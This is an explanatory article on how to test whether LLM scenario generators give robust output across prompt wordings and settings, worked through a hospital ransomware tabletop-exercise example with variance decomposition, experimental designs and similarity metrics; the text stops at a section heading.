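# Sensitivity analysis and prompt-robustness testing for LLM scenario generators

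## What an LLM scenario generator is and what can change its output

A scenario generator is a large language model (LLM), together with its prompts, settings and filters, that writes scenarios from a brief. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The brief is what the user wants the scenario to contain. The scenario is a description of a situation in which somebody has to act, such as a patient deteriorating, a power station losing cooling or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The trainee is whoever learns from the scenario, either a person or another AI model.

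The same brief can be worded in many ways, and the generator may produce a different scenario for each wording, or even when the wording stays the same. In sensitivity analysis, testers change the wording or a setting and measure how much the output changes. In prompt-robustness testing, they decide beforehand which requirements every scenario must meet and how much the rest may vary, then check whether the output stays within those limits across wordings and settings.

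### Uses

LLM scenario generators appeal mainly because writing scenarios by hand is slow. In clinical simulation, where staff practise on actors or mannequins, Barra, Rodella and colleagues (2025), in *From prompt to platform*, cite a common figure of 24 hours to prepare a scenario of 10 to 20 minutes. They estimate that the generator they built at a simulation centre in Novara, Italy, cuts development time by 70–80%.

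In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through an emergency in assigned roles while new information arrives as *injects*, such as an email, an alert or a news report. Cybersecurity teams and emergency planners use the format heavily. In *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, Hays and White (2024) write that an outside firm typically charges $30,000 to $50,000 to run an exercise. They got ChatGPT to start and moderate one from a single paragraph of instructions. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*. After 25 exercises with 743 participants, they found AI tools useful for producing variants of inject text, but no replacement for a designer's judgement about what an exercise should achieve or how hard it should be.

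*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates parts of the operations orders from which US Army trainees plan a battle. Engineers who test self-driving cars use generators to turn crash reports and traffic rules into scripts that a simulator can run. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of these systems. Some of them help train an AI. For example, a language model can set the traffic density for a driving program that learns by trial and error. Other generators, such as Anthropic's Bloom, write scenarios for testing language models.

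### A hospital asks for ransomware exercises

Suppose a hospital wants tabletop exercises to prepare its management team for ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment. Every exercise must contain a timeline, a decision about whether to divert patients to other hospitals, and a correct account of the hospital's duty to report the incident. These are fixed requirements, which must hold regardless of wording. The attacker's way in and the severity of the attack are free attributes, which can and should vary between exercises so that the team doesn't just learn to handle the same fraudulent email every year.

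Teachers already include legal duties in such material. *Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (2025) describes a ransomware lab that covers HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and data-breach notification laws. Testers can check whether an exercise states these duties correctly if the hospital's lawyers supply a one-page sheet listing which incidents the hospital must report, to whom and by when. An exercise passes if its account of the duty matches the sheet for the incident it describes.

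Here are two wordings of the brief.

> *Wording A.* Write a tabletop exercise on a ransomware attack for our hospital's management team. It must include (1) a timeline, (2) a decision on whether to divert patients to other hospitals, and (3) the correct reporting duty, taken from the attached sheet. You can choose how the attacker gets in and how severe the attack is.

> *Wording B.* Our hospital's managers need to practise for a ransomware attack, so please write them a tabletop exercise. You can decide how the attackers get in and how bad things become. Get our duty to report right (the sheet is attached), make the managers decide whether to send patients to other hospitals, and set out what happens and when.

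A colleague given either note would do the same job. Replacing A with B is therefore a meaning-preserving change, which alters the prompt but not the brief. But B has no numbered list, puts the reporting duty before the diversion decision, and doesn't use the words "timeline" or "divert".

### From brief to scenario

The user's wording rarely reaches the model by itself. Developers usually write a prompt template, which is fixed text with slots for details. In the Novara system, the educator supplies a diagnosis, a learner group, objectives, required actions and a patient's characteristics. Software then searches textbooks, research databases and clinical guidelines and adds what it finds to the prompt, a step called retrieval. Next, a chain of models writes the scenario. One model writes the objectives, and others write the patient, the stages of the illness and the teaching notes. Each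 prompt includes output from earlier steps. In a chain like this, the educator's words are a small share of what the models receive, and a change in an early output, such as a learning objective, can carry through to everything generated later.

The model itself writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

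$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks the next token. Suppose the hospital's exercise so far reads "The attackers came in through a", and the only possible continuations are "phishing" (score 2), "stolen" (score 1) and "supplier's" (score 0). At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.2, the probability of "phishing" rises above 99%. At 2, it falls to about half, and that of "supplier's" rises to 19%.

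Two related settings, top-k and top-p, exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at its default of 0.9 and temperature at 1, "phishing" and "stolen" together reach 91%, so the default rules out an attack through a supplier at this point in the text, even though the hospital's brief left that option open.

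The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next scores from the longer text. One random draw in the opening paragraph therefore affects which alerts appear, which staff member made the mistake and how fast the attack spreads. A run is one generation from one wording at fixed settings, and two runs of wording A can diverge from that single word. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, which removes the random draw, although rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token is chosen when the top scores are nearly equal.

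The model produces a draft. Some driving-test generators then use a program to check whether the simulator can use it. In the Novara system, another model reviews the scenario against the request and professional standards, and the educator edits and approves the result. Hans and colleagues have the model write some parts unaided, draft others for a person to approve, and only offer options for the parts that need the most judgement. Filtering and editing can hide variation in the drafts or add to it. Testing the raw drafts may therefore give quite different results from testing the finished scenarios, even for the same generator.

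### What can change the output

| What changes | What it might be for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Wording | A typo, a synonym or a full paraphrase such as B for A |
| Layout | Requirements in a numbered list or inside a paragraph |
| Order of instructions | The reporting duty first or last |
| Examples in the prompt | Last year's exercise included as a pattern |
| Retrieved material | A different guideline from the search step |
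| Settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, length limit, reasoning effort |
| Model version | A newer model behind the same product |
| Serving system | Software between hospital and model that drops or reinterprets a setting |
| Filters and editors | A stricter checker, or another reviewer |

Rewording a prompt can also drop a requirement by accident, which changes the brief. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. It used 60 requirements across three writing tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), so its results concern general text generation, not scenario generators, and the models are now old. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, the share was 22.9%. Success on unstated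 requirements also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on stated ones. The hospital's reporting duty is conditional, so leaving it out of the prompt would be especially risky.

Iob (2024), in *Nuclear Security*, used a GPT model to generate scenarios for a master's thesis on nuclear emergency drills. Iob found that a simple prompt produced scenarios without a detailed timeline, and that supplying a general structure brought them closer to drills designed by people. However, Yang and colleagues saw performance drop by as much as 19% as they added more requirements to a single prompt.

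The format of the input can matter as much as its phrasing. When Hans and colleagues described terrain to their generator in words alone, it confused directions and misread the layout. Full-size map images gave it too much detail. Simplified maps that showed only the relevant features worked better.

Temperature is the setting most people think of first, but users can no longer change it on some current models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The remaining setting is effort, which has five levels and controls how much the model reasons before and while it answers. Testers can still repeat runs on these models but cannot reduce the randomness.

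The serving system can also ignore a setting without rejecting the request. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a temperature setting for Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the setting has no effect. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own reasoning-effort setting on newer Claude models. Anyone who used that setting in May to compare low and high effort on those models was running the same configuration both times, so any difference they saw was variation between runs.

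A new model version can change the output even when the prompt stays the same. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 writes longer documents by default than Opus 4.8, and that lowering the effort does not reliably shorten them. Instructions to double-check the work, carried over from prompts for older models, now cause too much checking. Smaller updates can matter too. Yang and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o released about three months apart and found the later one 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it.

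### When a change is a fault

A scenario brief has no single right answer. The hospital could accept thousands of different exercises, and it wants more than one of them. Different outputs therefore don't necessarily mean the generator is broken, whereas a calculator that gives different answers for 6 × 17 and 17 × 6 is broken, and we can tell without knowing the right answer.

*Evaluating ASCERT* reports that ASCERT, a cyber-exercise generator, did not reliably produce the same simulation from identical inputs. The evaluators call for better stability, but also liken the variability to the unpredictability of real attacks. Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, cites the same variation as a reason to give the language model much less to do. Both responses are reasonable, because whether variation is a problem depends on what varies.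 A new attack route in the second run is welcome, but the run is useless for teaching if its evidence no longer supports the answer key.

In Härer's own ransomware exercise, a hand-built model of the incident fixes the events, their order, the machines involved, the evidence and the expected answers. The LLM writes only the descriptions of seven alerts, at temperature 0.2. A separate program then checks the fixed values it covers in the finished exercise against the incident model. Härer planted four errors, including an altered machine address and an event out of order, and the program caught all four. This demonstrates that the check can catch errors, but four cases give little evidence of how often it would miss one.

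For the hospital, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is a fault. One exercise might begin with a phishing email and disable two wards, while another begins with a stolen password and takes down the network. Although they have almost no sentences in common, both are acceptable if they contain the timeline, the diversion decision and the right reporting duty. A third exercise that repeats the first almost word for word but misstates the reporting deadline is faulty.

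Free attributes need limits as well. Severity needs a minimum, because an attack so mild that every ward keeps working makes the decision about diverting patients pointless. Variety matters too. If forty exercises in a row begin with phishing, each may pass on its own, but the set won't prepare the hospital for attacks that start another way. A generator is robust if its fixed requirements hold and its free attributes stay within stated limits across wordings and settings.

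The two kinds of content also interact. Whether the hospital must report, and how quickly, may depend on what the attackers did with patient records, so a change in severity can change which description of the reporting duty is correct. A checker therefore cannot look for just one approved sentence. Härer's program does not examine the LLM's free text, so it would miss a false statement in an alert description. In the hospital's exercises, the reporting duty would most naturally appear in such text.

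## How a prompt-sensitivity test is designed

Suppose the hospital generates one exercise from wording A and one from wording B. The attack disables 23 computer systems in the first exercise and 17 in the second. The wording may have caused the difference, but two runs of wording A might have differed just as much. A prompt-sensitivity test separates the effect of wording from this variation between runs. Testers fix the brief, choose which factors to change, write variants of the prompt, and check that the variants keep the brief's meaning. They then run each variant several times and calculate how much of the variation comes from each source.

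### Fixing the brief and choosing the factors

Testers list the fixed requirements and free attributes before they write any prompts, so they can later use the list to judge whether a rewording has changed the brief. They also choose at least one score, a number they can calculate for every exercise. The hospital might score whether the exercise states the reporting duty correctly (1 or 0) and count how many computer systems the attack disables, as a simple measure of severity.

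The factors are what testers deliberately change. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends varying the prompt's wording, character descriptions, starting conditions and model settings in simulations where language models play people. With a scenario generator, a new starting condition usually means a new brief. If the prompt adds that the attackers have already copied patient records, the exercise should change.

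Wordings and settings need different treatment. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats prompt wordings as a random sample from a larger population. Messing treats temperature and the choice of model as fixed levels that the tester picks deliberately, and compares temperature to a dose. Under this approach, the hospital would average over wordings, because it will never reuse most of the ones it tests and they stand in for everything its staff might type. It would report each model and effort level separately, because it must choose one of each.

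### Writing the variants

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how small changes to benchmark questions affect models' answers. It sorted the changes into four groups, which also make a useful checklist for generator prompts.

| Group | Changes | Example for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise | Typos, deleted function words, extra spaces, merged or split words | "timline", "di vert" |
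| Padding | Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt | Five line breaks before "Write a tabletop exercise" |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement | "Lives depend on this exercise" |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewriting | Wording B instead of A |

Added context needs the most care. Telling a model that a benchmark question is very important doesn't change the right answer, but a generator told that lives depend on the exercise might reasonably write a more severe attack. The hospital should either treat that added sentence as part of a new brief or decide beforehand that it must not change the attack's severity.

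Added context also makes the prompt longer, so testers need a control for length. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested 25 prompt versions on three models and six programming tasks, with three runs of each. Some versions included an instruction to think deeply or to consider several approaches. Others added text of the same length without such an instruction, and the amount of reasoning stayed at 0.96 to 1.05 times the baseline. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the increases that followed the instructions. All four phrasings of the request for several approaches increased reasoning, but the increase ranged from 3.0 times for a concise phrasing to 6.7 times for a verbose one, so a test with only one phrasing could have badly misjudged the size of the effect.

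The amount of noise also matters. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) studied models that write computer code, raising the share of mistyped characters or replaced words in steps from zero to the whole prompt. At high rates, the typos made the prompts essentially unreadable, so those results no longer show how models respond to changes that preserve meaning. The hospital could set its upper limit at the highest typo rate it finds in prompts its staff have sent.

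*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) divides paraphrases into 26 types in six categories, including word form, vocabulary, sentence structure and discourse. This list helps if the hospital wants to know which kinds of rewording matter, perhaps to write a style guide for its planners. If it only wants to know how much wording matters overall, it needs a realistic sample of prompts, which it could get by having five planners each write one from the same list of requirements. Having a model write the paraphrases is cheaper, but Romanou and colleagues warn that this may standardise the language and so make the prompts easier for other models to handle.

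### Checking that the variants keep the meaning

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They focused their checks on the four changes most likely to break this rule: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. Three experts labelled 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and change. GPT-5 applied the same rule to 100 examples per combination, 2,400 in all, and found five failures. The experts agreed with one another in about 89% of cases and with GPT-5 in 94%. The failures occurred where the logic depended on a small word or symbol, for example when a split broke up "greater than" or a deletion removed "of" from a relation between quantities.

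Three human raters scored the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to check that the raters used the whole scale. GPT-4o also rated the paraphrases, but it had written them, so the human ratings are better evidence.

The hospital can't copy this check directly because its brief has no single expected answer, but it can compare lists. Someone who hasn't seen the brief reads a variant and lists what the exercise must contain and what the prompt leaves open. The testers then compare that list with the original to catch lost requirements. For example, if a script deletes the short words from "a decision on whether to divert patients", the remaining "decision divert patients" can read as an order to divert them.

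It also catches added information, which the search for lost information can miss. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of originality, tests models with a baseline request to describe an alien creature and five rewordings of that request. One rewording states that the creature "evolved" on its planet, and another asks what it looks like and how it lives. A model that then writes more about evolution or daily life may simply be following the prompt. For a scenario generator, such additions would be small changes to the brief.

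Automatic similarity scores are a weaker check. Romanou and colleagues converted each question and its altered version into lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning, and found an average similarity of 0.962, where 1 is identical. Paleyes and colleagues checked their paraphrases with a related measure, BERTScore, and got scores between 0.95 and 1. But when they tried BERTScore on the generated programs, all 26,532 comparisons scored above 0.91, and they chose another measure because BERTScore separated the programs so poorly. A high score may be poor evidence that a paraphrase has kept every detail. Changing "report within 72 hours" to "report within 24 hours" in a long prompt would probably lower the similarity only slightly.

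### Separating wording from chance

Once the variants pass, the testers run each variant and the unchanged prompt several times. They should mix the order of the runs, because if they ran all of wording A on Monday and all of wording B on Friday, a change in the provider's software during the week would look like an effect of wording.

A random-effects model describes where each score comes from:

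$$Y_{bwr} = \mu + B_b + W_{bw} + R_{bwr}$$

$Y_{bwr}$ is the score of run *r* from wording *w* of brief *b*, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. $B_b$ is the brief effect, or how far exercises from this brief tend to lie above or below the mean. $W_{bw}$ is the wording effect, the further shift that comes from one particular wording of that brief. $R_{bwr}$ is the run effect, which covers everything that still differs when the testers repeat the same wording. If the three effects are independent, their variances add up:

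$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_R^2$$

The hospital has only one brief, so the analysis omits the brief effect. The hospital writes five wordings of the brief, runs each ten times and counts the disabled systems in each of the 50 exercises. The mean counts for the five wordings are 17.2, 18.4, 19.6, 22.0 and 22.8, with a variance of 5.6. The variance among the ten runs of a single wording averages 16.

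Not all of the 5.6 is due to wording. Even if the wordings had no effect, averages of ten runs would differ by chance, with a variance of about 16/10 = 1.6. Subtracting that gives the wording variance:

$$\hat\sigma_W^2 = 5.6 - \frac{16}{10} = 4$$

The total variance is 4 + 16 = 20, so wording accounts for 20% and run-to-run variation for 80%. If a planner rewords the prompt and gets a milder attack, the change is usually due more to chance than to the new wording.

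Running each wording only once cannot separate the variance caused by wording from the variance between repeated runs. If the hospital generated one exercise from each of five wordings, it would expect the scores to have a variance of about 20, the sum of both parts. But the same variance could also come entirely from wording or entirely from differences between repeated runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question once and assumed that repeated runs would hardly differ, so they describe their estimate of the prompt's share as an upper bound.

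In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) argue that much research on prompts has this weakness. They had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs per combination of model and prompt. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. The prompts' share of the variance therefore depends on what is scored, and the hospital's 20% for disabled systems would not apply to the reporting duty. The share also depends on which prompts are tested. Five of the ten prompts added a strategy, such as a creative persona or a worked example, so the 36% does not measure the effect of rewording alone.

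Five wordings also leave the 20% very uncertain. If the effects follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a 95% confidence interval for the wording share runs from about 1% to 74%. More runs of the same five wordings would help little, because the test would still have seen only five examples of how people write. With *V* wordings and *n* runs of each, the variance of the estimated overall mean is

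$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{Vn}$$

This is a simplified form of a formula that Messing uses to plan tests. It gives 1.12 for 5 wordings with 10 runs each, and 0.48 for 25 wordings with 2 runs each, which also uses 50 generations. Fifty wordings with one run each would give 0.40, but the hospital could then no longer separate the effect of wording from chance. Two runs per wording are enough to separate them, so extra generations are usually more useful for testing new wordings.

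Testers can easily misidentify the cause of a wording effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) grouped prompts for LLM judges by features such as length, sentence structure and choice of verb. These groupings appeared to explain 26–48% of the variation in how well the judges agreed, but random groupings of the same five paraphrases explained just as much, because two or three groups can always account for much of the difference among five items. How strictly the prompt specified the output format did explain more than chance at first, but the effect almost vanished in a set of prompts written to cover that feature.

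### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Setting the temperature to zero and running each wording once to remove the run effect changes what the test measures. Messing points out that greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, hides variation that users will see at higher temperatures. Some current models, such as the Claude Opus models, also do not allow a temperature of zero.

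A test at temperature zero can hide a large difference between two wordings or exaggerate a small one. Suppose that, at the temperature the hospital uses, the attack starts with phishing in 95% of exercises under wording A and 55% under wording B. Phishing may well be the greedy choice under both, in which case the test would show no difference. Now suppose that both wordings split almost evenly between phishing and a stolen password, with phishing slightly ahead under A and slightly behind under B. The greedy outputs might then describe completely different attacks, although planners would hardly notice a difference in normal use. To learn what planners will get, the hospital has to sample at the settings they will use.

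Hosted models may also give different answers to identical requests at temperature zero, because rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

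Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Willison (2025) excerpts, attributes most of the variation between identical requests to server load. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch's size varies with traffic and can affect how the hardware groups its additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins.

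Traffic from other users is only one reason the same prompt can produce different results. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, which rules out the influence of other users, and studied differences that arise when a server reuses stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the returned token probabilities fluctuated.

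Paleyes and colleagues measured the effect on finished output by running every prompt five times at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote nearly identical programs each time, while Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 were less stable. For the open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, programs from the same unaltered prompt had an average similarity of only about 0.7 out of 1. These are older models writing code, but open-ended tasks resemble a scenario brief more closely than standard coding exercises do. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these calculation differences shift token probabilities most when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This is another reason to expect the problem in scenarios, which have many points where several continuations are plausible, such as how the attackers get in.

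A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can remove these differences. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for the SGLang server software that slows generation by about 34% on average. At temperatures above zero, the mode also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Testers still need many runs, each with a different seed, but they can reproduce a faulty exercise exactly and look for its cause.

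### Choosing which combinations to run

Suppose the hospital now wants to test six factors with two levels each: formal or informal phrasing, a list or a paragraph, the reporting duty first or last, typos or none, padding or none, and low or high effort. These make 2⁶ = 64 configurations. The designs below differ in how many of them the hospital has to run. The numbers given are for configurations, so with ten runs of each, the hospital would generate ten times as many exercises.

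| Design | 6 factors | 12 factors | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 7 | 13 | All interactions |
| Full factorial | 64 | 4,096 | Nothing among the levels tested |
| Fractional factorial | 16 | 32 | Cannot separate some interactions from others |
| Morris, 10 paths | 70 | 130 | Which factors interact with which |
| Sobol, 500 base samples | 4,000 | 7,000 | Which pairs interact, unless testers add more runs |
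| Adaptive search | Set by budget | Set by budget | How much each factor matters on average |

**One factor at a time** starts from a baseline prompt and makes each change separately. It works well if the effects add up. Suppose instead that, at high effort, paragraph prompts produce attacks that disable 18 systems on average and list prompts produce attacks that disable 22. At low effort, the averages are reversed. A tester who starts with a paragraph at high effort concludes that lists make attacks more severe, which is false at low effort. Such interactions occur in practice. Romanou and colleagues found that the effect of two changes on benchmark accuracy could even depend on which they applied first.

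**A full factorial design** runs every configuration, so it reveals every interaction, but each additional two-level factor doubles the cost, and much of the extra spending may add little precision. In a test of LLM judges on a safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at 9 times the original cost. A full design with five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find where most of the variance lies before spending the rest of the budget.

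**A fractional factorial design** runs a chosen subset of the full set of configurations. For example, to test three changes (a list layout, the reporting duty placed last, and typos), the hospital could run four of the eight configurations, one with each change alone and one with all three. Typos are then present exactly when the other two changes are both present or both absent, so the hospital cannot tell an effect of typos from an interaction between layout and order. The 16-configuration design in the table avoids this problem for single factors, but it still cannot separate the interactions of some pairs of factors from those of other pairs.

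**Morris screening** starts from a random configuration and changes every factor, one after another, then repeats the process from other random starting points. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), which discusses simulation models, notes that *r* of these paths with *p* factors require *r*(*p* + 1) configurations. Each path gives one estimate of each factor's effect. A factor is important if its effect is large on average, ignoring sign. If the estimates for a factor vary widely between paths, its effect probably depends on other factors. However, the estimates also vary because outputs differ randomly between runs, so a tester who runs each configuration only once may mistake chance for interaction.

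**Sobol indices** express a factor's importance as a share of the variance. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026), a study of how people sense heat, gives the standard formula for the first-order index, which measures what factor $X_i$ explains by itself. The total-effect index adds every interaction in which the factor takes part:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

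$X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the factors except $X_i$. The first formula averages the score at each level of the factor and measures how much those averages differ. The second holds all the other factors constant and measures how much the score still varies. In the example of lists and effort, both layouts average 20 systems, so layout has a first-order index of zero. But once effort is fixed, the attack disables either 18 or 22 systems depending on the layout. If these are the only two factors and repeated runs don't differ, layout's total-effect index is 1. A large gap between the indices indicates an interaction. To find which pair of factors is responsible, testers need the second-order indices that *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) also defines.

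Sobol indices require a single numerical score and factors that vary independently. The usual sampling method takes about *r*(*p* + 2) configurations, with *r* often in the hundreds or more. The hospital's six two-level factors give only 64 configurations, so it can run them all and calculate the indices directly instead of sampling. Sampling is worthwhile when factors have many levels, such as the rate of typos or the value of top-p.

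Run-to-run variation can badly inflate the total-effect index, which is often estimated by comparing pairs of outputs whose prompts differ only in the factor under test. If the hospital ran each prompt only once, the outputs would differ by chance even if the factor had no effect. With the earlier variances of 4 and 16, the estimated index for such a factor would be about 16/20, or 80%. The hospital would have to average several runs of each configuration before comparing them, or estimate the chance variation and subtract it.

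Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a study of how models answer a political questionnaire. They drew 300 configurations of eight factors with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the levels of every factor. For each configuration, they read the model's probabilities for the four possible answers and calculated the average score and its variance directly, without repeated runs. The hospital can't list every exercise that a generator might write, so it has to estimate the average and variance from samples of the generator's output.

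**Adaptive search** looks for the worst case. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied it to language models acting inside a scenario, as drivers on a simulated motorway. The possible changes were to switch between two driving styles, remove up to three of four kinds of sensor data, remove the examples, add sensor noise and shuffle the details, which gives 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 configurations. Testing them all in 20 traffic situations, with five runs each, would take 24,000 generations. Their search instead makes one change, samples several decisions and checks whether the driving has become more erratic or more dangerous. It then mostly tests combinations that build on the harmful changes.

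The hospital could use the share of exercises that misstate the reporting duty as its measure of harm. If moving the duty to the end of the prompt raised that share, the search would keep that change and also try typos or a different layout. The search may find a dangerous combination that random sampling would miss, but it won't show how often planners would write such a prompt. Because it selects the worst results, it can also pick out configurations that did badly by chance. If all 64 configurations misstated the duty in exactly 5% of runs, and each was run five times, there would still be a 77% chance that at least one failed twice or more. The hospital should therefore run the worst configurations again and use only the new runs to estimate how often they fail.

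## How differences between generated scenarios are measured

Researchers who test models on benchmark questions usually measure accuracy, the share of answers that match an answer key. A scenario brief has no single right answer, so testers have no key for the generated exercises.

Accuracy is a crude measure of sensitivity to wording, even when there is an answer key. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) point out in *POSIX* that one model may give the same wrong answer to every wording of a prompt, while another gives a different wrong answer each time. Both have an accuracy of zero, but only the second is sensitive to wording.

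Testers of scenario generators therefore need other measures. The right choice depends largely on whether they are checking the fixed requirements or the spread of the free attributes.

### Checklists of fixed requirements

The simplest measure is a list of yes-or-no questions about each exercise. If $c_{wrk}$ is 1 when run *r* of wording *w* meets requirement *k* and 0 when it doesn't, the pass rate over *n* runs is

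$$\hat p_{wk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} c_{wrk}$$

The difference between the pass rates of wordings A and B estimates how much the wording affects whether exercises meet that requirement. The hospital should also report how many exercises meet all three of its requirements. If each requirement is met in 95% of exercises and the failures are independent, only about 86% of exercises meet all three.

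The questions have to be precise. The answer to "Does the exercise mention diverting patients?" would be yes even if the managers had already diverted them, leaving the team nothing to decide. Asking "Does the exercise ask the managers whether to divert patients, without giving the answer?" would catch that fault.

A checklist misses everything that isn't on it, and a perfect pass rate doesn't show whether the exercises differ from one another.

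### BERTScore and embedding similarity

Text-similarity measures don't require a list. The method that needs the least computation converts each exercise into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a more detailed comparison. A language model called BERT converts every token into an embedding that also reflects the surrounding words. BERTScore then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. For texts *x* and *y*, with embeddings scaled to length 1, the formulas are

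$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_i\, \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_j\, \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In BERTScore, *P* (precision) measures how well *x* covers the content of *y*, *R* (recall) measures the reverse, and *F* combines them. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) describes using BERTScore to compare a generated story with a reference story. The hospital has no reference exercise, so it would compare generated exercises with one another.

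Raw similarity scores tend to cluster near 1, as Paleyes and colleagues found with generated programs. Testers therefore often rescale a raw score *F* to $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where the baseline *b* is typically the average score of unrelated texts. If *b* is 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 becomes 0.40. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change which pairs rank as most similar.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used 1 minus the rescaled *F* to compare the advice that models gave in a simulated crisis. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1. To interpret the values in between, they had GPT-4o mini answer the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, at four lengths and then edit its answers in several ways. They scored each answer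 against its edited copy. The average score was 0.08 when the edit replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered clauses or sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the structure. The researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differ at least somewhat in meaning.

This calibration probably doesn't carry over to long scenarios. The crisis advice averaged between 50 and 120 tokens, depending on the model, whereas a tabletop exercise can run to several pages. Shrivastava and colleagues found no link between length and score for the three edits above, but those edits changed most of the text. When they added one irrelevant sentence, longer answers had lower scores because the sentence made up a smaller share of the text. A wrong reporting deadline is an even smaller change, so in a five-page exercise it would probably score below the 0.08 for synonyms.

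Two good exercises with different attacks would probably score well above 0.25. The threshold would flag a difference the hospital wants and miss an error that makes an exercise useless. The original BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens at once, so testers who use it must split a longer exercise or lose the end of it.

The hospital could repeat the calibration with its own material. It would take twenty good exercises and make copies with synonyms substituted, paragraphs reordered, a wrong deadline, or the diversion decision removed. It would also compare good exercises that the generator wrote independently. If a wrong deadline scores no higher than a few synonyms, the measure can't be used to check the reporting duty. It may still help find near-duplicates in a set that should be varied.

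### Clustering by mutual entailment

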